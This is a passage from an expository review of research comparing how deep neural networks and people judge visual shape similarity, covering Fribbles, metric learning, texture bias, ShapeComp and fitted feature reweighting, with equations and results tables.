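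The inference model ends by comparing pixels, which is all the pixel model does, but it does better because it first recovers a solid object and allows for the camera angle. This is good evidence that people's choices depend on solid shape. It is weaker evidence that they compare parts, because neither the inference model nor the ideal observer matches one block with another; the blocks are only a way to describe a solid. The ideal observer also disagreed with a large majority of people on about 16 of the 120 high-confidence trials, so people must be using something besides the best overall match between two solids.

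### Fribbles and a learned distance

German and Jacobs (2020), in *Can machine learning account for human visual object shape similarity judgments?*, tested parts more directly and with far more data. They used Fribbles, which are essentially monochrome objects that look vaguely like creatures and have no familiar names. All the Fribbles had the same body, with four places where a part could attach and three possible parts for each place, giving 3⁴ = 81 objects. The researchers rendered each from 14 viewpoints, for 1,134 pictures.

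Ninety-nine people each made 175 choices between two probes, 17,325 in all. They were told to judge three-dimensional shape and ignore the viewpoint. Sixteen of each person's trials were catch trials, in which the matching probe could appear from a different angle than the target. Only 33 people got 15 or 16 of these right, and 25 got 11 or fewer, where guessing would give about 8. German and Jacobs kept everyone's data but also analysed the attentive and inattentive groups separately.

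They didn't use an unfitted comparison. For each way of describing the pictures as lists of numbers, they learned the distance that best predicted people's choices, a procedure called metric learning. The distance had the Mahalanobis form:

$$d(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^{\top} M\,(x_1-x_2)$$

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the lists for two pictures, and *M* is a square matrix of weights. If *M* has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, *d* is the ordinary squared distance. A larger value on the diagonal gives a particular feature more weight, and nonzero values off the diagonal make combinations of features count. *M* must be "positive semidefinite", meaning no distance can be negative. This is a fitted transformation because the weights are fitted to human choices.

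Each choice supplies one constraint. If someone picked probe *x*₂ over probe *x*₃ for target *x*₁, then *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) should be smaller than *d*(*x*₁, *x*₃) by a margin of at least 1. People contradict themselves and each other, so no matrix can satisfy every constraint. The algorithms therefore look for the *M* that minimises a total penalty:

$$r(M) + C\sum \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + d(\text{target},\text{chosen}) - d(\text{target},\text{rejected})\bigr)$$

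A satisfied constraint adds nothing to the sum. The term *r*(*M*) discourages solutions that fit noise in the choices, and *C* sets the balance between the sum and *r*(*M*).

In the toy case, such a fit can correct the two-unit layer's one disagreement with people. When B is the target, C is closer in the layer, but people pick D. If *M* has *a* and *c* on its diagonal and *b* in the two other places, the squared distance from B is 9*a* to C and 9*a* + 12*b* + 4*c* to D. Setting *a* = *c* = 1 and *b* = −0.5 makes these 9 and 7, so D is now closer. But the squared distances from object A to C and D change from 16 and 20 to 16 and 12, which reverses a choice that used to match people's, so the score stays at 11 out of 12.

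No other matrix does better, because a Mahalanobis distance can stretch or shear an arrangement of points but can't bend it. The trial with target B requires 3*b* + *c* < 0, and the trial with target A requires 4*b* + *c* > 0. Since *c* can't be negative, the first condition makes *b* negative, so 4*b* + *c* is negative too and the second condition fails.

### Pixels, VGG-16 and parts

German and Jacobs compared three descriptions of the Fribbles. One was the 230,400 pixel values of each picture. Another was the 7 × 7 × 512 values output by the last convolutional stage of VGG-16. They compressed each of these to 100 numbers per picture, keeping over 95 per cent of the variation, because a matrix for the full set of pixel values would have had 53 billion entries.

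The part code records which part each Fribble has in each of four places. Each place has three options, so the code is 12 numbers, each 0 or 1, and it is the same from all 14 viewpoints.

The researchers fitted *M* on some of the choices and tested it on others. With the pixel code, the best algorithm predicted about 62 per cent of the attentive group's choices. VGG-16 did only slightly better, and its other stages gave similar results. With the part code, the better algorithms predicted 71 to 72 per cent of all participants' choices and 78 to 79 per cent of the attentive group's.

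The part code has a small advantage unrelated to how people compare different shapes. Catch trials make up 9 per cent of the data, and the part code puts identical Fribbles at a distance of zero from any angle. This accounts for at most a few points of the gap, which is around 15.

The fitted matrix also shows how people chose. Before fitting, the part code treats any two different parts as equally different. If *M* has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, two Fribbles that differ in one place are always 2 apart. An off-diagonal value of 0.5 for two particular parts reduces that distance to 1, so fitting *M* can reveal which parts people find alike. The fitted matrix gave large weights to differences between parts with very different solid shapes and small weights to differences between similar ones. The values that link parts in different places stayed close to zero, so the model predicted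 choices by comparing each part with its counterpart in the same position. The weights were more even for the attentive group than for the inattentive group, whose choices depended on a few conspicuous differences.

### Reading the parts from the network

A poor score for VGG-16 could mean that its output lacks information about parts, or that it contains this information in a form that a Mahalanobis distance can't use. To find out which, German and Jacobs trained small networks of one or two layers to produce the 12 part values from the VGG-16 code and, separately, from the pixel code.

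The small networks named the parts almost perfectly when they were trained on a random four-fifths of the pictures and tested on the rest. But they did poorly when they were trained on pictures from 11 of the 14 viewpoints and tested on pictures from the other three.

The random split makes the task easy because the small network was trained on every part from every angle, even though the test pictures contain new combinations of parts. It can learn what each part looks like from each of the 14 viewpoints separately, without learning how those views are related. The near-perfect result for the pixel code supports this interpretation, since a compressed list of pixels does not represent solid parts. The VGG-16 code did better than the pixel code from new angles, so recognition training helped, but it did not produce a description of the parts that holds from any angle.

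The parts are therefore decodable from VGG-16 in the weak sense that Kubilius and colleagues warned about. A person who knows a Fribble from 11 angles would presumably have little trouble with a twelfth, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Training a network on people's choices

Metric learning keeps the code fixed and adjusts the distance. German and Jacobs also tried the reverse. They kept the ordinary squared distance and trained networks to produce a new code, *f*(*x*), in which the chosen probe would lie closer to the target than the rejected one. The quantity that training tries to reduce is called the triplet loss:

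$$L = \sum \max\bigl(0,\; \lVert f(t)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(t)-f(n)\rVert^2 + m\bigr)$$

where *t* is the target, *p* the chosen probe, *n* the rejected one and *m* the margin. Engineers had used this loss with great success in FaceNet, a network that learned to place pictures of the same face close together.

The researchers trained two-layer networks on the pixel and VGG-16 codes, and a small convolutional network on the pictures. All of them predicted people's choices worse than metric learning did with any of the three codes. During training, the average loss stayed around the margin *m*, and improving predictions for some choices made predictions for others worse. Sometimes a network collapsed and gave every picture the same code, which makes all distances zero and the loss for each choice exactly *m*.

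The networks could have reproduced the successful part-based metric, but training didn't find that solution. Suppose a network's second-to-last layer produces the 12 part values, as small networks had already done. If its last layer multiplies them by a matrix *B* for which *B*ᵀ*B* = *M*, the squared distances between its outputs equal those of the part-based metric. Such a *B* exists for every positive semidefinite *M*.

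German and Jacobs suggest that this is because finding *M* is a convex problem, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than its near neighbours. Finding the weights of a network isn't convex. One of their four metric-learning algorithms supports this explanation, because it searched for a factor of *M* instead of *M* itself, which is also a non-convex problem, and it did worse than the others on the part code. But they offer this as their best answer and haven't demonstrated it, and there are other possible explanations. FaceNet learned from millions of examples, which a special procedure had selected to be informative, while German and Jacobs's networks had only thousands.

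Work on a different kind of triplet suggests that the data matter a good deal. In *Transfer of View-Manifold Learning to Similarity Perception of Novel Objects*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2017) retrained AlexNet with triplets made of two views of one object and a view of another object from the same category. After retraining, its distances matched people's similarity judgements of unfamiliar objects significantly better. Lin and colleagues used a network that could already recognise objects, included the comparison objects it handled worst for each pair of views, and never trained it on human choices. The failure with the Fribbles is therefore evidence about small networks learning from a modest number of noisy choices, not about the triplet loss in general.

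### What the winning models were given

An obvious objection to both studies is that the winning models had information about the objects that the networks lacked. This applies less to the inference model, which had the rules for building objects from blocks built in but had to work out from each picture which blocks were there. The part code involved no pictures. German and Jacobs plausibly assume that people can pick out the parts of a Fribble, and they acknowledge that the part code gave metric learning the relevant information "for free". The part code's score of 78 to 79 per cent is therefore evidence about what people compare once they have recognised the parts, not a measure of how well a rival vision system works.

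Erdogan and Jacobs reply that the people in their experiment hadn't seen such objects before either, and that the studies favourable to networks had also used networks trained on ordinary photographs. This is partly fair, but people have had a lifetime of experience with boxes and bricks.

*CogSci 2016 Submission Supplementary Materials* also describes fitting a linear transformation of each network's output to 70 per cent of people's choices and testing it on the rest. AlexNet rose from 62 to 66 per cent on all trials and from 73 to 75 on the high-confidence ones. GoogLeNet fell from 64 to 63 on all trials and rose from 68 to about 72 on the high-confidence ones. None of these changes was significant, and the inference model still did better than both networks. However, the whole experiment produced only about 3,000 choices outside the catch trials, far fewer than later studies have used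 to fit networks to odd-one-out choices, so the results don't rule out an improvement from fitting to more data.

The Fribble experiment has a harder problem, because the part code differs from the VGG-16 code in two ways. It describes the object in parts, and it stays the same when the viewpoint changes. German and Jacobs claim both properties for human judgments in the title of a conference abstract on the same data, *Human Visual Object Similarity Judgments are Viewpoint-Invariant and Part-Based*, but none of the three codes has one property without the other. A Fribble's four parts also specify it fully, so any exact description of its solid shape would amount to a list of parts. The near-zero weights between different places do suggest that people compared the Fribbles part by part, but this may not hold for objects that have no obvious joints.

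The inference model did poorly in an independent test on such objects. In *Skeleton-Based Shape Similarity*, Destler, Singh and Feldman (2023) generated smooth, limbed nonsense shapes, showed people one to three examples of a made-up category, and asked them to pick other members from a grid of 36. They then tested how well several models predicted these choices, including a later version of the inference model from *Visual Shape Perception as Bayesian Inference of 3D Object-Centered Shape Representations* (Erdogan and Jacobs, 2017). The inference model ranked last of six for flat shapes and fourth of five for solid ones. In both cases, it predicted the choices less well than a small network trained only to read handwritten digits and a model that measures the distances between corresponding points on two outlines. Destler and colleagues' own model, which compares the branching axes, or skeletons,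 of two shapes, predicted the choices best.

These shapes weren't made of blocks, so the inference model's built-in vocabulary no longer suited them. The solid ones were also all shown at the same slight slant, which removed the variation in viewpoint that had given the model its advantage. The result fits the view that networks do badly on the block objects and Fribbles mainly because the distances between their representations change with the viewpoint. It doesn't support the idea that people generally see shapes as assemblies of simple solids, although the skeleton model's success suggests that the arrangement of limbs matters to people.

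### Viewpoint in more recent networks

The pretrained networks in the block and Fribble experiments all date from 2012 to 2014 and had learned to classify photographs. Jacob and colleagues, who reported no effects of solid shape or natural parts, also tested VGG-16 and other networks trained to classify objects.

O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested newer networks on a related task in *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*. They showed 200 people an object and asked which of two other pictures showed the same object from a different angle. The wrong answer was always another object from the same category, such as a second chair. People were right 89 per cent of the time. Using unfitted distances, 25 convolutional networks averaged 70 per cent and 25 vision transformers averaged 71. Four networks trained without category labels averaged 73.

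German and Jacobs had wondered whether networks trained to rely less on surface texture would do better with Fribbles, which have hardly any texture. O'Connell and colleagues tested three such networks, which scored 68 per cent, slightly below the ordinary ones. Reducing reliance on texture evidently isn't enough to make a network's distances stable across viewpoints.

This task has a correct answer, so it measures whether a network can match a solid object across views, not how similar people find two different objects. The results support the claim about viewpoint for a much wider range of networks, but have no bearing on the claim about parts. The gap between networks and people is also not a fixed property of neural networks. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) describes networks that match people's accuracy on a three-dimensional shape task after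 learning from several views of natural scenes, with no built-in assumptions about objects.

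## The case that networks compare local features rather than whole shapes

Networks and people also differ on flat silhouettes, which have no unseen side, so viewpoint can't explain every difference between them. Some researchers attribute these differences to scale. They argue that people compare global shape, while a network trained to recognise objects responds to small pieces of an image, such as a corner, a stretch of edge or a patch of fur. On this account, the network's output depends very little on how the pieces fit together.

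Ordinary photographs are a poor test of this claim because particular local features and global shapes usually occur together in them. An animal with a zebra's outline nearly always has a zebra's stripes. A network that responded only to stripes would still place zebras close together, so its distances would match people's judgements of shape even though it ignored global shape. The nine unfamiliar objects that Kubilius and colleagues used have the same problem. A proper test needs images that share local features but differ in global shape, or the reverse.

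### Silhouettes, glass figurines and outlines

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on several kinds of altered picture. They first filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, so that a teapot had the dimples of a golf ball and a camel had a zebra's stripes. Of its 1,000 possible labels, VGG-19 ranked the shape's label first for 5 pictures, the texture's for 4, and an unrelated label for the other 31. It gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals.

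Removing the misleading surface did not always help. VGG-19's first choice was wrong for all 20 photographs of glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings, although people name such pictures easily. It did much better with solid black silhouettes. The correct label was among its top five for 20 out of 40, which is broadly consistent with what Kubilius and colleagues had found. But that number fell to 9 when the silhouettes were red and to 7 when they were white on black, even though the shapes were the same.

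One silhouette showed a bear drawn mostly with straight lines. People recognised it, but VGG-19's top answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but don't resemble a bear overall. Baker and colleagues concluded from mistakes like this that the network was using the shape of short stretches of contour. This would also explain why it did better with manufactured objects than with animals. A hammer can be identified from its claw alone, whereas many animals have similar contours close up and differ mainly in their proportions.

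### Rearranged parts and jagged edges

To test the idea directly, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 could classify (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) and made two versions of each. In one, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local edges. In the other, they kept the global shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. Ten students wrote down what they saw in the rearranged silhouettes, and another ten did the same for the jagged ones.

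| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People, one-second view | People, unlimited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
| Jagged edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

VGG-19 got only one of the rearranged silhouettes wrong, the shirt, which it labelled "sweatshirt". Its labels for the jagged silhouettes included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, presumably because a sawtooth edge looks like curly fur.

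The contrast is striking, but it comes from six pictures and one network. The two tasks also differ, because a person can describe a rearranged violin as pieces of a broken guitar, as one student did, while the network has to divide its probability among 1,000 intact objects. People's scores may have dropped partly because they were reluctant to call rearranged parts a camel.

The experiment shows that local contour influenced VGG-19's answers far more than the arrangement of parts did, while the reverse is true of people. Baker and colleagues also claim that the network has no access to global shape, but the results don't establish this. Rearranging the parts reduced the probability of the correct label by more than half on average, so either the arrangement mattered somewhat or the cutting damaged some local features. The failure with jagged edges may be a case of what they call the latency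 problem, in which a network contains shape information that has no visible effect because other cues outweigh it. A sawtooth edge introduces strong evidence for fur, and that evidence may outweigh an outline the network also represents.

### Relations between parts

Naming objects is different from judging their similarity, so the distances between shapes inside a network may not show the same weakness. Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023), in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects*, examined the internal representations of convolutional networks trained to classify large sets of objects. People are especially sensitive to relations between an object's parts, possibly because these relations are very useful for telling categories apart. If so, any system that learns to classify objects should acquire the same sensitivity.

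Suppose a short bar joins the side of a long upright bar slightly above its middle. Sliding the short bar up by a centimetre leaves it above the middle, but sliding it down by a centimetre puts it below. The bar moves equally far in both cases, but only the second move is a relational change. A system that compares positions should rate the two new shapes as equally different from the original, while a system that compares relations should rate the second as more different.

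The networks behaved like the first kind of system. When Malhotra and colleagues controlled the deformations precisely, the number of relational changes best predicted people's behaviour, while the networks were equally sensitive to all the changes. The researchers then changed the training data so that only relations reliably indicated an object's category, but even this didn't make the networks more sensitive to relations in general.

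Their explanation, which resembles Erdogan and Jacobs's, is that people use the image on the retina to work out what object is in the world, and they interpret a changed relation as a change to that object. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, but they are good evidence against the idea that learning to classify is sufficient. They also fit Biscione and colleagues' finding that networks lack people's sensitivity to relations.

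However, this result differs from Baker and colleagues'. A network that responds equally to every displacement is sensitive to where the parts are, but not especially to changes in their relations. If VGG-19 were completely insensitive to arrangement, a relational change that left the local contours intact would hardly affect it.

### A model built from measurements of the outline

If people compare global shape, a model that measures whole outlines should predict their judgements better than a recognition network. *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* (2021) tests this with a model, ShapeComp. To build it, Yaniv Morgenstern and colleagues started with 109 ways of describing an outline, from simple measures such as area and perimeter to complex ones such as the branching skeleton inside it.

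No single description of a shape is enough, because each misses some changes. Solidity, for example, is the proportion of a shape's convex hull that the shape fills, where the convex hull is the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the shape. Solidity changes when a shape swells but not when it rotates. The direction of a shape's longest axis is much more sensitive to rotation than to swelling.

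The descriptors also come in different units, so Morgenstern and colleagues needed a common scale. They measured all 109 on 25,712 animal silhouettes and divided each difference by the largest difference for that descriptor in the whole collection. They then combined the scaled differences for each pair of shapes *i* and *j* into a single distance:

$$D_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{109}\hat d_{ijk}^{\,2}}$$

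Here *d̂* is the scaled difference on descriptor *k*. Many descriptors overlap, and multidimensional scaling of the distances showed that 22 dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation among the silhouettes. These dimensions make up ShapeComp, no part of which is fitted to human judgements. The descriptors most closely related to them are based on "shape context", which records where the rest of the outline lies relative to each point on it. ShapeComp therefore depends heavily on the arrangement of the whole outline, although it includes some local measures, such as curvature.

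For familiar animals, distances based on ShapeComp's underlying descriptors correlated at 0.63 with how people arranged the silhouettes. People's knowledge of the animals probably affected these arrangements, so the researchers generated new outlines with a generative adversarial network, in which two networks are trained together: one produces outlines and the other learns to tell them from real ones. The new outlines look like objects, but people don't agree on what they are.

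Fourteen people rated the similarity of 250 pairs of these outlines, and their average ratings correlated with ShapeComp's distances at 0.91. Another 19 people chose which of two probe shapes was more like a target. They tended to pick the one closer to the target in ShapeComp, even though both overlapped the target by the same amount. In a third test, people arranged sets of 25 outlines by similarity. For three of the four sets, ShapeComp matched their arrangements about as closely as the differences between people allowed. In the fourth, people gave more weight than ShapeComp to features such as an apparent tail.

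Recognition networks did much worse than ShapeComp on both the ratings and the arrangements. The researchers measured similarity as the straight-line distance between shapes in each network's final layer, which has one unit for each of the 1,000 categories. Even the best network, ResNet-101, correlated poorly with people by comparison. The outlines had no surface texture, so misleading texture can't explain the gap.

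The comparison favours ShapeComp somewhat, because the researchers chose the 250 pairs to cover a wide range of ShapeComp distances. If the ratings are proportional to those distances plus some random noise, a correlation of 0.91 means that the distances explain 83 per cent of the variance in the ratings. With half the spread of distances and the same noise, the correlation would be only 0.74, even though the model would be just as accurate. But people's ratings also varied widely over these pairs, so a network whose distances followed the ratings would have scored well too, and the choice of pairs doesn't explain the networks' failure. It is less clear whether they failed because they rely on local features, since the study didn't check which features their distances depended on.

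### Two verdicts on unfamiliar shapes

Kubilius and colleagues had concluded that networks represent shape much as people do, and the ShapeComp study concluded that they don't. Both tested GoogLeNet.

Neither the novelty of the shapes nor the choice of layer can explain why the same network did well in one study and badly in the other. Both studies used unfamiliar shapes, and Morgenstern and colleagues deliberately followed the earlier study in using the top of the network. An intermediate layer might have done better, but that wouldn't explain why the two studies got different results from the same layer.

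The studies did use different distance measures. Kubilius and colleagues used a correlation-based distance, which ignores the overall strength of the activations. With straight-line distance, two outlines that produce the same pattern at different strengths are far apart. This difference may have contributed, but Kalfas and colleagues also used straight-line distances and found that a network's last layers matched people's sorting of abstract shapes almost perfectly.

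A more likely reason is the way the shapes vary. The nine objects form three clear groups, the 36 letters come from six fonts, and Kalfas and colleagues compared only five group averages. A network can score well on such sets just by separating the groups. Suppose that people rate pairs of the nine objects from different groups 5 points further apart, on average, than pairs from the same group, and that ratings vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1 point. A network that gave every pair within a group the same distance, and every other pair a single larger distance, would correlate with the ratings at 0.91, although it would contain no information about finer differences.

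The generated outlines form no such groups. They vary continuously, and the researchers smoothed all of them, so their local edges are fairly similar. The shapes on which networks agreed well with people differ in local features such as spikes and strokes. The local-feature account therefore predicts both the good agreement on groups that differ in their local edges and the poor agreement on smooth outlines that differ mainly in overall form. Neither study tested this explanation. A direct test would vary local edges and overall form independently in one set of shapes and collect similarity judgements for all of them.

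### Drawings and photographs

Local features include surface texture as well as edges. Networks trained on ImageNet have a texture bias: they tend to classify an image by its texture when its texture and shape suggest different objects. In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) investigated how this bias affects which objects a network represents as similar. A line drawing keeps an object's outline but loses its texture, so a network that compared global shape should represent much the same objects as similar in drawings as in photographs.

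They used photographs of 42 objects, cropped from their backgrounds, and had an artist make a detailed drawing and a simpler, more distorted sketch of each. For each VGG-16 layer they examined, they computed separate dissimilarity matrices for the photographs, drawings and sketches, then correlated these matrices with one another.

The photograph and drawing matrices became more alike up to the fourth of the network's five pooling layers (layers that condense the output of those before them), and then their correlation fell sharply. The correlation between the photograph and sketch matrices was close to zero by the penultimate layer. Drawings and sketches remained similar to each other and increasingly clustered apart from the photographs.

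The late layers of an untrained copy of the network showed no such fall, so recognition training produced the separation, although it also slightly increased the agreement between photographs and drawings in some earlier layers. This complicates the view that training to name objects makes a network's geometry more human. The layers nearest the labels, where Kubilius and colleagues found the clearest preference for perceived shape, represent photographs and drawings of the same objects most differently.

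To find out how much of this was due to texture, Singer and colleagues tested a VGG-16 trained on "stylized" ImageNet, a version that replaces the images' textures with those of other pictures, so that shape is a better guide to the category. The table gives the percentage of images that people and the two networks named correctly.

| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 96 | 90 |
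| VGG-16, ordinary ImageNet | 79 | 14 | 2 |
| VGG-16, stylized ImageNet | 79 | 50 | 14 |

The new training also reduced the fall in correlation between photographs and drawings in the late layers. Texture bias is therefore part of the explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained network still failed on most of the sketches, whose distorted contours and proportions people cope with easily.

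Singer and colleagues also collected odd-one-out choices from 742 people, separately for photographs, drawings and sketches. The instructions didn't mention shape, so people could also go by what the objects were. The ordinary VGG-16 matched people best on photographs, but its similarity matrices for drawings and sketches still correlated with people's, even in the last layers. Training on stylized images mostly improved the match for drawings and sketches. The ordinary network had evidently kept some of the relevant structure, because when the researchers retrained only its later layers on about 51,000 drawings, it named drawings as accurately as photographs. It still had difficulty with sketches. Its early and intermediate features had been learned from photographs alone.

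### Networks trained on larger collections

Most of these results come from networks designed in 2015 or earlier and trained on ImageNet, so they may not apply to current ones. Some vision transformers, for example, could still tell figure from ground after researchers replaced the textures, so they depend less on texture than the older networks.

Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, compared older and newer networks on 11 four-sided figures, ranging from a square to a completely irregular shape. They measured how different the figures looked to people by how quickly and accurately people spotted the one that differed from the rest. The best networks, trained on more than a billion images, correlated with people at close to 0.9, against a noise ceiling of 0.99. A model that lists geometric properties, such as right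 angles and parallel sides, reached 0.68, and every network trained only on the standard ImageNet dataset scored lower. The size of the training dataset predicted a network's score far better than its architecture or number of parameters.

Whether two sides are parallel or equally long depends on how separate parts of a figure relate, so it can't be determined from any one short piece of edge. The result is therefore evidence that some newer networks represent the kind of relations that earlier ones seemed to neglect. However, the figures were very simple, and Pajot and colleagues used whichever layer of each network matched people best.

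The newer networks still had trouble with drawings. Pajot and colleagues depicted 24 people, objects and places, each as a photograph, a line drawing and a cartoon made only of segments, triangles, squares and ellipses. For each picture, they ranked the 24 pictures in another format by their distance from it in the network. The correct match had an average rank of 2.2 in the best network. A random order would give an average of 12.5, and people would always rank the correct match first, because they recognise all the cartoons immediately.

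## The case that networks hold the right information with the wrong weights

Singer and colleagues' network named drawings poorly until they retrained its later layers, so its earlier layers must already have contained much of what it needed. Some researchers similarly think that a trained network contains most of the features people use to compare objects, but that its distances give too much weight to some features and too little to others. If so, a fitted transformation could improve a poor match by reweighting or mixing the features to suit human judgements.

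In the earlier example, the layer's geometry groups objects by their proportions because 98 units respond to proportions and only two to spikiness. Multiplying the outputs of the two spikiness units by 10 leaves the information in the layer unchanged but raises the distance between a spiky and a smooth object from 1.4 to 14.1. That is more than the 9.9 for a change of proportions, so the geometry now groups objects by spikiness.

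We can expect the proportions to be wrong because a network that learns category labels only has to keep the categories separable. As Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, this doesn't require pictures of tabby cats to be closer to pictures of other cats than to pictures of raccoons. The network's last layer computes a weighted sum of features for each category, so it can make up for a feature with small values by giving it a large weight. *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016) argues that since the network already uses a linear transformation to get from its features to category labels, another might get from the same features to human similarities.

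### Reweighting a similarity matrix

Studies of fitted transformations usually start from similarities instead of distances. Let *X* be a table with one row for each image and one column for each feature. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their rows, which means multiplying their values on each feature and adding up the results. For all pairs at once, this is

$$S = XX^{\top}$$

where *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped. A linear transformation multiplies *X* by a square matrix of weights, *W*, which replaces each image's features with new ones. Transposing a product reverses its order, so the new similarities are

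$$S' = (XW)(XW)^{\top} = XWW^{\top}X^{\top}$$

The diagonal values of *W* weight single features and the off-diagonal values mix features, as in the matrix *M* that German and Jacobs fitted to choices between Fribbles. The similarities also determine the distances, because the squared distance between images *i* and *j* is *S*ᵢᵢ + *S*ⱼⱼ − 2*S*ᵢⱼ. After the transformation, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance with *M* = *WW*ᵀ.

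### From similarities to choices

Fitting *W* to human choices requires a rule that turns similarities into predictions. Simply taking the closest pair, as an unfitted comparison does, treats a near miss and a bad mistake alike and ignores the fact that people are often divided. The softmax rule gives every pair a probability instead:

$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

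where *i*, *j* and *k* are the three objects and *a* and *b* are the two that a person might leave together.

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to dimples and one that responds to roundness. A golf ball produces the values (2, 1), a dimpled metal thimble (2, 0) and a glass marble (0, 1). The golf ball and thimble then have a similarity of 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, and the marble is the odd one out. Now let *W* halve the first feature and double the second. The values become (1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the choice reverses:

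| Pair left together | Odd one out | Original similarity | Probability | New similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball and thimble | Marble | 4 | 93.6% | 1 | 4.7% |
| Golf ball and marble | Thimble | 1 | 4.7% | 4 | 93.6% |
| Thimble and marble | Golf ball | 0 | 1.7% | 0 | 1.7% |

Somebody judging shape would presumably pick the thimble. The usual penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For this choice, the penalty is 3.07 with the original weights and 0.07 with the new ones. A computer searches for the *W* that minimises the average penalty over all the choices plus a second penalty on large weights, which reduces the fitting of noise.

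The overall size of the weights also affects the predictions. Halving both of the original features would divide every similarity by four. The marble would still be the most likely odd one out, but its probability would drop from 94 per cent to 54. So the fit also adjusts how strongly the predictions favour one answer, to match how far people agree. A two-probe choice involves only two similarities, and the same rule becomes the logistic function of the difference between them.

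### Ratings of photographs

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, used ratings instead of choices. They collected six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within each set from 0 to 10. Every pair received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 ratings.

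The best of their networks was VGG, whose last hidden layer has 4,096 units. They gave each unit *k* a single weight *wₖ* and predicted the similarity of images *i* and *j* as

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

where *f* is a unit's output. This is an ordinary regression problem, in which each predictor is the product of two outputs of the same unit. They also penalised large weights.

The table gives the percentage of variance in people's ratings that the similarities explained. The last column measures how well people's ratings agreed with one another.

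| Photographs | Unfitted | Fitted, tested on new pairs | Fitted, tested on new images | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58 | 84 | 74 | 90 |
| Automobiles | 51 | 79 | 58 | 83 |
| Fruits | 27 | 53 | 36 | 57 |
| Furniture | 19 | 67 | 35 | 65 |
| Mixed | 37 | 72 | 54 | 70 |
| Vegetables | 27 | 52 | 35 | 62 |

The scores for new pairs are close to the agreement among people, but they overstate how well the method works. When the test pair is a zebra and an otter, the fit has already used ratings comparing the same zebra and the same otter with about 99 other animals each, so it can learn about those particular photographs. The scores for new images come from a stricter test, in which no image appears in both the training and the test data. On average, only about two-fifths of the improvement remains in this test. Rescaling existing features alone still improves the scores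 in every set.

The weights were also specific to the kind of object. When Peterson and colleagues fitted them to one set of pictures and applied them to another, the predictions were worse than unfitted ones in all 30 combinations. Weights fitted to fruits explained 14 per cent of the variance in similarity judgements for animals, while the unfitted similarities explained 58 per cent. This is partly because 120 pictures of fruit carry little information about features that matter only for animals. But psychologists have also long held that people attend to different features in different comparisons, and Peterson and colleagues suggest that their weights play a role similar to this attention. If so, the correct weights for a network depend on the comparison being made.

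Fitting one set of weights to all six kinds of photograph doubled the variance explained, from 30 to 60 per cent. The paper also describes fitting the weights to five kinds and predicting the sixth, with scores between 53 and 63 per cent. I would be wary of these scores if they do describe the sixth kind, because weights fitted to other things would then score 62 per cent on furniture, while weights fitted to furniture itself score only 35 per cent on new pieces.

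A second experiment tested the weights on a task other than rating. Peterson and colleagues took 120 new photographs of each kind, predicted all the similarities without collecting ratings, and divided each set into two, three or four groups of similar images. Another 2,880 people then learned the groups by trial and error. They learned groups based on the fitted similarities better than groups based on the unfitted ones. Fitting made the groups harder to learn when the similarities came from older, hand-built image features instead of the network's. The network's features evidently contained relevant information that the hand-built ones lacked.

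The method is also useful for large image sets. People can't feasibly rate all of the almost 50 million pairs in a set of 10,000 photographs, but a network with suitable weights can estimate the similarity of every pair.

### Mixing features as well as rescaling them

Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) argue in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* that a single weight for each unit may be too restrictive. The units of a layer are only one possible set of axes for describing its points. The network's last layer could undo any rotation of those points and assign exactly the same labels, so a unit need not correspond to a feature that means anything to people.

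The golf ball shows why this matters. Suppose that one unit outputs the sum of the dimple and roundness values and the other outputs their difference, both divided by √2. All the similarities stay the same. If *a* and *b* are the weights on the two units' contributions, the similarities become:

- golf ball and thimble: 3*a* + *b*
- golf ball and marble: (3*a* − *b*)/2
- thimble and marble: *a* − *b*

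The golf ball and marble are closer than the golf ball and thimble only if *a* + *b* is negative, and closer than the thimble and marble only if *a* + *b* is positive, so no weights can make them the closest pair. A full matrix *W* can, because it can mix the two units to recover dimples and roundness before rescaling them.

Attarian and colleagues compared these options on people's judgements of which of two bird photographs was more similar to a target photograph. They used 13 photographs of each of 16 species, and people's answers yielded 112,784 such comparisons. Unfitted similarities from VGG-16 predicted 67.8 per cent of them, Peterson and colleagues' method predicted 78.0 per cent, and a full matrix predicted 90.3 per cent.

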